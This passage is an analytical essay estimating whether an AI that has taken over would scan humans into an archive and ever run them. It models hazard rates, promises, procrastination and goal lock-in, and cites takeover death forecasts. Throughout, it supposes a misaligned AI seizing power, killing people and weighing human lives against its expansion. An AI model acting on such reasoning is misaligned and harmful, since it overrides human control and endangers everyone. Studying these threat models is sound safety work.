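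Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs to learn respect for other beings' boundaries from human culture. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing humans alone. This motive protects archived people much less than living ones. The AI would have a reason not to scan anyone who objects, but once people existed only as files, it might see running them as creating someone new.

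### Consent and promises

Many people would not agree to this. Someone who thinks an emulation would be a different person, like a twin with the same memories, would see the scan as death no matter when the emulation was run. Others might accept emulation but refuse to live under the AI that had killed them, or accept a wait of fifty years but not of a trillion.

A few people already choose to have their brains preserved, and *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* raises the possibility that AI will change the world they wake up in faster than the usual projections suggest. But they agree to storage in the hope of being revived when medicine allows, and that doesn't mean they agree to wait until an AI has finished expanding.

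An AI could ask people first. If each conversation took as much computing as a human brain uses, the AI could interview everyone on Earth for ten minutes each in about a day and a half on the world's AI chips of March 2026. But asking before a violent takeover would reveal the plan, and asking afterwards would leave people little real choice if the only alternative to the archive was death.

The AI could also ask people after scanning them, by running each person for an hour, explaining the situation, and letting them choose whether to keep running, return to storage or be erased. Doing this for everyone would take about eight days on the March 2026 chips. The AI would learn how many people minded waiting, but by then it would already have emulated anyone who had never wanted to be emulated.

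A promise might constrain the AI more than concern for people would. For example, the AI might promise to revive an army that surrendered or engineers who helped it.

If an AI ran people to keep a promise, the wording of the promise would affect how long it could wait. An AI that had promised only to preserve people could archive them and never run them. If it had promised to run them one day, it could put that off forever without quite breaking its word. The promise would limit the wait only if it set a date or tied the revival to an event that will happen. A promise to revive people at the thousandth doubling of the AI's power supply, for example, would set no limit, because a thousand doublings will never happen.

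Archived people can't complain if an AI breaks its promise to run them. An AI that cared about the promise only because of its reputation would need someone else to watch, such as another AI or an alien trading partner. It would want to have kept the promise before meeting that observer, so waiting would appeal to it less than to an AI that only wants to sell its archive.

### Is an archived person dead?

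Anyone forecasting how many people would die in a takeover has to decide whether to count people in storage as dead, and that choice can change the total a lot. In his notes, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person would reject it on reflection, including when they would reject it because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. In his earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he didn't count it as killing if "the AI cryonically preserves everyone's brains and then revives people later".

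By that standard, deferral isn't killing if the AI does revive people, which nobody can check until the wait is over. The notes also define extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If an AI archived everyone and ran them only after a thousand years, nobody would be alive or running in year 300, and whether humanity was extinct would depend on whether stored people count as dead or paused. The definition covers people whom the AI has digitized and emulated, so it doesn't clearly settle the status of a scan that has never run.

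Greenblatt thinks an AI that took over would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 70 per cent likely to have one strong enough to make it do so. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motive would be large, making up more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about.

If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. About 15 points of that 25 come from industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people. In an earlier comment, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then later lowered it to perhaps 20 per cent.

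These estimates are for keeping people alive, so they can't simply be used as the chance that an AI would run an archive. Suppose that in all of the 70 per cent of cases where a motive suffices, the AI archived people instead of sparing them, and ran them later. Almost everyone would then be biologically dead after almost every takeover. Greenblatt's test would count the archived people as dead only if they rejected what had happened to them. If half did, those cases alone would account for the deaths of 35 per cent of people on average across all takeovers.

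Levin disagrees with Greenblatt's forecast and thinks intermediate death tolls are much less likely. He gives a 29 per cent chance to extinction or a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, 63 per cent to AI killing fewer than 1 per cent of people, and 8 per cent to anything in between. Those figures include futures without a takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

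His main reason is that people who saw an AI's factories about to boil the oceans would fight back desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate carefully. When today's AIs defy people, he says, it is usually because they have lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. But deferral assumes an AI that compares the value of early computing with its interest in people and chooses the better date. An AI like the one Levin describes might destroy the brains in a rage or run them all on the first day. A fight to the end, which he also envisions, would leave fewer brains in a state worth preserving.

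### Why not keep people alive instead?

In a comment on the post about MIRI's strategy, Greenblatt objected that keeping people physically alive wouldn't take many more resources than scanning them, so anyone who expects an AI to scan people should also find it plausible that it would spare them. Another commenter said the difference was roughly zero compared with everything the AI would eventually own. An AI with a strong enough preference to save brain-states should therefore also leave people alone, especially since most of them would want that.

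The objection is stronger because archiving everyone in a hurry could delay the AI longer than keeping them alive would.

Greenblatt thinks people could nevertheless end up as uploads, either because they wanted to or because keeping their bodies alive was too great a burden for the AI. He finds the second reason somewhat implausible, because the burden would most likely come from a conflict in which killing people helps the AI, and a conflict would threaten the uploads too.

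Some motives don't require living people. MIRI's communications manager argued that, whatever an AI was trying to do, there would almost certainly be a better way to do it than keeping human bodies running. A critic answered that this misses the claim that the AI might care about people for their own sake. Both points seem right, but about different AIs. An AI that wants human minds for study or a future sale needs only the archive, and living people would be in its way, but the archive is a poor substitute if the AI cares about people or respects their wishes.

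The difference in resources could also matter to an AI that cares very little about people. Redwood Research estimates that if people made up between a trillionth and a billionth of what an AI cared about, it might upload them and take the planet. Greenblatt concedes that if the share were below a billionth, a slight benefit from killing people would be enough for the AI to do it.

Soares's worry that people might build a rival superintelligence is a weak reason to prefer the archive. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that several superintelligent AI police for each person would use few resources compared with the person's upkeep. On today's chips, three guards that each used as much computing as a human brain would together need about a kilowatt, a tenth of the power needed to grow one person's food under lamps. Guards that needed a hundred times as much computing would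 use more power than growing the food, though better chips would soon reduce their power use.

Most people would care a great deal whether an AI kept humans alive or only stored their minds. The MIRI commenter who doubted the alien trade distinguishes people who are biologically alive from people who could only be revived from stored information. He said that if MIRI's staff thought an AI was likely to leave even a few humans biologically alive, they wouldn't be comfortable saying that AI will kill everyone. Other commenters disagreed about how the public would see it. One thought ordinary people would find brain-states on a hard drive much more alarming than life on Earth under an AI's surveillance. Another expected most people to see scans at the mercy of an AI as equivalent to everyone dying, or worse.

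For people who die in the takeover, the AI no longer has this choice. Greenblatt guesses that seizing power would kill about a quarter of people on average, even if industrial expansion didn't then kill everyone else. An AI that regretted those deaths could preserve only the brains it reached in time. Living relatives might then ask when it would run the people who died, and they would notice the wait.

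## How likely is it that the archive would ever be run?

For anyone in an archive to live again after a takeover, the AI would have to make the archive, and the archive would have to survive. A motive for running people would have to last as long as the archive, or appear later. Whoever held the archive would have to find running people worth the resources, and someone would then have to do it. If an AI did archive nearly everyone, a rough guess is that there is a 25 per cent chance it would run most of them, but the evidence is so thin that the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 75 per cent.

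The overall chance is the product of the five steps:

P(run) = P(made) × P(survives) × P(motive) × P(worth the price) × P(someone acts)

Each factor is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Ignoring this condition will probably make the answer too low. Suppose that half of the AIs that make archives care about people and have a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the last three steps, while the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of passing each step is 50 per cent, and ½ × ½ × ½ is 12.5 per cent. The true figure is 36.5 per cent, because the AIs that pass one step are mostly the same ones that pass the next.

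### Running the archive before losing it

Let *r* be the yearly chance that somebody starts running the people in the archive. As before, *h* is the yearly hazard rate for losing either the archive or the motive, but here it counts only permanent losses. An AI with a firm plan would know when it would start, so *r* describes the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know the plan or what might change it.

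If both rates stay constant, the chance that the archive is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−(*r*+*h*)*t*). The chance that somebody ever runs it is the chance that it is still waiting in each year, times the chance of running it in that year, added up over all years:

∫ *r* e^(−(*r*+*h*)*t*) d*t* = *r*/(*r* + *h*)

In the table, *h* is one in a million per year.

| Yearly chance of running the archive | Chance that somebody ever runs it | Average time until it runs or disappears |
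|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 91,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 9% | 910,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 million years |

The chance that the archive is ever run depends only on the ratio of *r* to *h*. An AI that was a thousand times slower both to run the archive and to lose it would be just as likely to run it eventually. A long wait is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the archive will never be run. It matters more whether the chance of running it in a given year stays larger than the chance of losing it.

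### Losing interest and regaining it

The people in the archive can never be run once it is lost. But if the AI merely stops caring about them and doesn't erase them, they might still be run, because it may later meet a buyer for the archive or build a successor that cares more about them.

Let *a* be the yearly chance of losing the archive itself, *m* the yearly chance that its owner loses interest, and *b* the yearly chance that interest returns from any source. By the same reasoning as before, interest returns before the archive disappears with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). Only a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the lapses are permanent, so the effective hazard rate is

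*h* = *a* + *ma*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose that each year an AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running its archive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing interest and a 1 in 1 million chance of losing the archive. If it never regains interest, the chance that it ever runs the archive is 9 per cent. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of regaining interest, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Cutting the yearly chance of losing the archive to 1 in 10 million then raises it to 90 per cent.

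Under these assumptions, an archive made purely as insurance would be almost as likely to be run (45 and 89 per cent), since interest could appear for the first time while the archive waited. Safe storage matters much more if motives can come back. But nobody knows how large *b* is. It would be zero if a single AI controlled everything within reach, never changed its goals and never met anyone else.

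### If the danger shrinks with time

A constant hazard rate is probably too pessimistic for an AI that keeps improving its storage. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government might reach "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are sure of ten years in power could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. An AI could protect an archive in the same way.

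If every stage carried a 1 per cent risk of losing the archive and lasted twice as long as the one before, the archive would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving 35 stages. Those stages would last more than 270 billion years, by which time Sandberg and colleagues expect the universe to be cold enough to start computing. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per decade, the archive would have only a 50 per cent chance of lasting about 700 years.

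Suppose instead that the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years. The yearly risks then add up to 0.144 over all time, so the chance that nothing ever destroys the archive is e^(−0.144), or 87 per cent. If the archive also had a constant yearly chance of being run, however small, the probability that it is eventually run would be at least 87 per cent.

But *r* might fall too, for instance because the AI had learned most of what it wanted to know about people, or because the stability that protected the archive also left fewer reasons to open it. If *r* and *h* both started at 1 per cent a year and halved every ten years, the archive would have a 12.5 per cent chance of being run and a 12.5 per cent chance of being lost. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, it would stay intact for as long as the AI lasted but never be run.

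### What might end the wait

The resources needed to run people should keep falling for some time after the AI has stopped needing its computers for growth. Eventually, running the archived people could take fewer resources than storing them. At the physical limit of efficiency, 80 years of life for everyone would take the energy in 47 milligrams of matter, while even the smallest archive would weigh about four tonnes, or 85 million times as much. An AI that was still keeping the archive would have no good reason to decide that running it took too much energy.

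An AI would also gain little by destroying the archive to free up space, since the archive's four tonnes are about 2 parts in 10²⁷ of the sun's mass. It might still erase the people stored there because it disliked them or feared what a rival could do with them.

Settling other stars could make the archive more likely to be run, because each colony could hold a backup. If an AI sent backups to 10,000 colonies, and each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of ever running its copy, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.995 per cent. Colonies too far away to send a message home would have to make many of their own decisions. But if they all ran copies of one AI with the same goals, they would probably all decide the same way, and the chance would stay close to 0.1 per cent.

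### How waiting can turn into never

However, there is no deadline for running an archive. An AI that wants to spare living people has to make sure they have food now and protect them before its factories kill them. Archived people lose nothing if the AI waits another year, and because that is true every year, the AI could put off running them indefinitely.

Greenblatt raises a related problem in Redwood Research's notes. People and human organizations, he says, "basically never do a good job" of carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to whatever else they are doing, partly because of transaction costs. An AI might be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, understand this about itself, and still never get around to it. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely, and that an AI in the middle of a massive industrial expansion might be better placed than a human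 organization to attend to such priorities. He was writing about living people, whose deaths would limit how long an AI could procrastinate, so the risk seems greater for an archive.

The comparison with organizations is weak in one respect. A company ignores small tasks because its managers have limited time, but an AI could start another copy of itself to think about the archive. A thousand years of human-level thought would take no more computing than running a thousand people for a year. Lack of attention could delay an AI for a while, but it is a poor explanation for a delay of a million years.

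A good planner wouldn't wait forever just because waiting looked slightly better today. It would compare whole plans, including the plan of never acting, and pick a date. An AI with worse planning could get stuck. Economists often model procrastination with a person who gives full weight to today and multiplies the value of everything later by some factor β less than one. Suppose an AI thinks this way. Let *V* be the value of running people, which comes over the following years, and *C* the cost, which comes at once. Suppose that neither is changing any more. If the AI runs people today, it expects a net value of β*V* − *C*. If it plans to run them next year, it expects β(1 − *h*)(*V* − *C*). It acts today only if

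*C*/*V* < β*h*/(1 − β(1 − *h*))

If β is 1, the AI runs the archive whenever *V* is larger than *C*. If β is 0.9 and the yearly risk to the archive is 1 in 10,000, the AI runs it only if *C* is less than about a thousandth of *V*. If the risk is one in a million, *C* has to be less than about a hundred-thousandth of *V*. The safer the archive is, the more easily an AI with β below 1 puts off running it, and each year it sincerely expects to run it the following year.

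Even this AI would probably run the archive in the end, because by then it would have to give up so little to do so. If it owned only the sun and valued running people at a billionth of everything it cared about, *C*/*V* would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ on today's chips, once it no longer needed them for growth. It would keep delaying only if the yearly risk were below about 4 in 10¹⁸.

An agent can also postpone a task because it trusts its successors too much. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) summarizes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The usual illustration is a button that somebody has to press eventually, on any day. Each day's agent can leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the successor will ensure the button gets pressed. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

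In the theorem, each agent trusts the next because its own axioms prove that the next agent's axioms are sound. If this chain never ends, the axioms can be true only in number systems that contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. An agent relying on them could prove that the button will eventually be pressed, even if that day is later than any that will actually come. An AI that repeatedly replaced itself with better versions could make the same mistake with an archive if every version trusted the next one to run it.

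The AI could avoid postponing the run forever by setting a deadline or allowing only a fixed number of handovers. It could also start the archive at random, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. At an annual hazard rate of one in a million, the archive would then be run 99 per cent of the time, without anyone having to choose the best moment.

If several AIs shared responsibility for running the archive, each might wait for the others to do it. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study games in which a group must take a burdensome action a certain number of times before time runs out. They find that a rational agent tends to put off its share of the work. The time limit makes further delay risky for those agents, but joint owners of an archive wouldn't have a time limit unless they had agreed on one.

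A capable AI should be able to foresee these failures, which humans described decades ago and know several ways to fix. If an archive is never run, the more likely reason is that its owner never much wanted to run it, or stopped wanting to.

### Would the AI keep its goals?

An AI with a slight interest in people would have to keep that interest through a long expansion and many redesigns. The fullest argument that this is possible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to exist yet, so by this definition an AI could lock in running its archive a million years in advance.

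MacAskill summarizes the method they propose. Suppose a ruling power wants to enforce a constitution indefinitely. It builds an AI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, gives it control of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places. The working AIs keep learning, and their goals may shift. To catch this, the ruling power occasionally reloads the stored original and has it check the working AIs. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

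An AI could use the same method to preserve its interest in people, or a promise to run them. Two AIs could also make a treaty and choose an AI that both had inspected to enforce it. If an AI made the promise to humans, the people who negotiated it would be in the archive. An AI that wanted to honour the promise could run one of them every thousand years or so and ask whether it was still keeping it.

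An AI might not want to keep its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent that can rewrite its own code has to meet two conditions to avoid harming its goals. It has to foresee the consequences of changing itself, and it has to judge them by the goals it has now. An AI that met both conditions and wanted to run people in a million years would keep that goal, because it would foresee that otherwise nobody would run them. An AI that judged each future by whatever goals it would have at the time could instead give itself a trivially easy goal and abandon the archive.

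People disagree about whether rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal on Monday and doesn't pursue it on Tuesday has never failed to pursue a goal it had at the time. In the LessWrong discussion, Southan stressed that they aren't predicting that AIs will abandon their goals, only claiming that doing so wouldn't be irrational in this sense.

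A critic there replied with an example like the paper's. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic said that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at the moment of deciding, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. The critic seems right about any agent that cares how the world turns out. Another commenter thought AIs are likely to have preferences of that kind, since humans do and current AIs seem to. Southan found this plausible, though it concerns the AIs people are likely to build and doesn't cover every possible superintelligence.

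The economist Robin Hanson doubts that stable goals are so easy to arrange. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AI's values would be separate from the rest of the system, so that it could protect them while the rest kept learning. If they were separate, an AI could store its goals as one small file with many copies, and guarding them would be no harder than guarding one person's scan.

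In response to the historical evidence, MacAskill argues that the causes of past change may end. Rulers die and can't choose their heirs' values, rivals conquer them, and new technology upsets their plans. An AI needn't die, it can design its successors, and it may eventually run out of new technologies to discover. That possibility also weakens the comparison with software, which mostly stops working because the machines and programs around it change. Reloading the whole original system, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, avoids the need for a separate file of its values, but the original AI might not be able to understand a successor a million times more capable than itself.

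None of this evidence comes from a system that has lasted a century. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, listed lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

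An AI's slight interest in people might be more easily lost than its main goals, because a redesign that accidentally dropped it would barely change what the AI did. But the AI would have the resources to check. A billionth of the sun's output is about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 20,000 times the power humanity uses now. An AI that gave people a billionth of its resources could use a small part of that to make sure its successors still cared about people, and have enough left to run everyone.

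Lock-in would help the archived people only if the AI wanted to run them when its goals were fixed. In the formula for the effective hazard rate, it would reduce *m*, the chance of losing interest, but also *b*, the chance of regaining it. If the AI had no interest at that point, lock-in would rule out kinder successors. Expanding aliens could still change the outcome by buying the archive or destroying it in a war.

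### What people have done with the things they stored

Of the groups that have stored things for an uncertain future in recent decades, the early cryonics companies have the worst record. Perry (1992), who works at Alcor, a cryonics organization in Arizona, found that all but one of the seventeen documented freezings up to 1973 ended in failure.

Most of the losses happened for lack of money. Andrew Mihok's relatives refused to pay, and he thawed after two weeks. Paul Hurst's son stopped paying when he moved to Australia. Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California put four bodies into one capsule in a cemetery vault near Los Angeles. He seems to have let them thaw by about the end of 1971, after their relatives had stopped sending money. He and others didn't check a second capsule often enough, and around 1974 somebody found that it had been without liquid nitrogen for a long time.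 In New Jersey, a policeman looked after his wife's capsule himself for years. Rough handling while clearing ice from the lid caused a leak, more leaks followed, and he gave up in 1980.

Perry's account gives rough dates for fourteen of the sixteen losses. Those fourteen people stayed frozen for about three and a half years on average. Including the survivor's years up to 1980, the hazard rate was a little over one in five per year. At that rate, a patient would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty years.

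The survivor is James Bedford, whom Nelson's group froze in January 1967. He lasted fifty years, almost certainly because his yearly risk of being lost was much lower. His son moved him between storage sites for two decades and then handed him over to Alcor. *Evaluation of the Condition of Dr. James H. Bedford* (Darwin, 1991) describes a brief external examination on 25 May 1991, when Alcor moved him out of a capsule welded shut since 1970. According to Inside Science, the body had stayed frozen and showed no obvious deterioration.

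Losses have been rare since then. Perry counts perhaps five or six among later patients. He concludes that only people who have arranged to be preserved themselves should look after others, because relatives without such plans tended to lose interest. One family turned down an offer to keep a man's head frozen for free and had him thawed and buried. An AI might meet Perry's condition automatically. It would presumably keep backups of itself, and an archive stored in the same system would get the same care.

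A woman whom Alcor froze in 1990 turned out to have left a will saying she didn't want to be frozen. Her husband fought the case through the California courts and lost, and she was buried in 1994. An AI that respected people's wishes might likewise erase people in its archive who wouldn't have wanted to be kept.

The cryonics record is evidence about *h*, the rate of loss, but not about *r*, because nobody yet knows how to revive anyone. Frozen embryos are better evidence about *r*, since clinics can thaw and use them whenever their owners ask. American clinics held about 400,000 in 2002 and probably hold well over a million now. Many belong to couples who have finished having children and keep paying the storage fee without deciding what to do with the rest. Some stop paying and stop answering letters. Clinics are often reluctant to destroy such embryos in case the owners come back and sue,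 so the embryos stay frozen.

Occasionally someone other than the owner wants a stored embryo. In 2025 an American woman gave birth to a boy from an embryo frozen in 1994. The original owner had paid to store it for about thirty years and then given it up for adoption. The new parents wanted a child, and the embryo's age made little difference to them.

An archive can be used in ways that weren't possible when it was made. For example, scientists froze cells from Willa, a black-footed ferret, in 1988, eight years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. By 2020 all living black-footed ferrets were descended from only seven animals, and Willa wasn't one of them. A clone of her was born that December, restoring some of the species' lost genetic variety. But the San Diego collection that kept her cells has samples from more than 10,000 animals, and scientists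 have cloned only a handful of them. A clone is also a different animal from the original, whereas a faithful emulation would at least remember being the archived person.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, opened in 2008 to keep spare copies of the world's crop collections. Its first withdrawal came in 2015, after the Syrian war had cut an agricultural research centre off from its seed bank near Aleppo. The centre took back about 38,000 samples, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh seed to the vault in 2017. The centre had a definite need and no other convenient source, and it still existed to ask for its own seeds.

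These records cover a few decades and human keepers, so they are a poor guide to how long an AI's archive would last. An AI wouldn't lose its archive because it ran short of money for liquid nitrogen or moved abroad. The records are better evidence about motives, though they overrepresent samples that were used, because a cloned ferret gets into the news and an unopened tube doesn't. People usually opened a store when they needed something specific that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. They rarely opened one just because it had become cheap, and they almost never used all of it. If an AI treated its archive the same way, it would run a few people when it needed them and leave the rest in storage.

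The comparison with stored embryos could also be too pessimistic. A couple who used a spare embryo would have to raise the child, which takes far more effort than storage and explains much of why couples delay. An AI with a star's energy would need only a tiny fraction of it to run everyone.

### Numbers for the five steps

The table gives three guesses for the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. These are only judgments that seem consistent with this evidence.

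| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI archives nearly everyone | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| The archive survives for long enough | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Somebody has a motive for running most of them | 5% | 35% | 80% |
| Running them is worth the price | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Somebody does it | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| All the steps after the archive is made | 1% | 27% | 74% |
| All five steps | 0.02% | 4% | 37% |

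The first row is low because sparing people or letting them die would usually be easier than preserving nearly everyone while robots were scarce.

The estimated chance that somebody would act roughly matches Greenblatt's view that a small priority is unlikely to be put off forever. Perfect storage would raise the middle estimate for an existing archive by only about one percentage point, while doubling the chance of a motive, from 35 to 70 per cent, would double the estimate. The motive is also the step with the least evidence, because it depends on what a future AI would want after training.

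An AI would be much more likely to run somebody from the archive than to run most people in it. Study, testing or a trial for a buyer might each be reason enough to run a few, so a middle guess for the chance that it has a motive might be 80 per cent instead of 35. With slightly better odds on the last two steps, the chance that it ever runs anyone from an archive would be about two in three. These extra cases would barely raise any one person's chance of being run, since the AI would run so few people.
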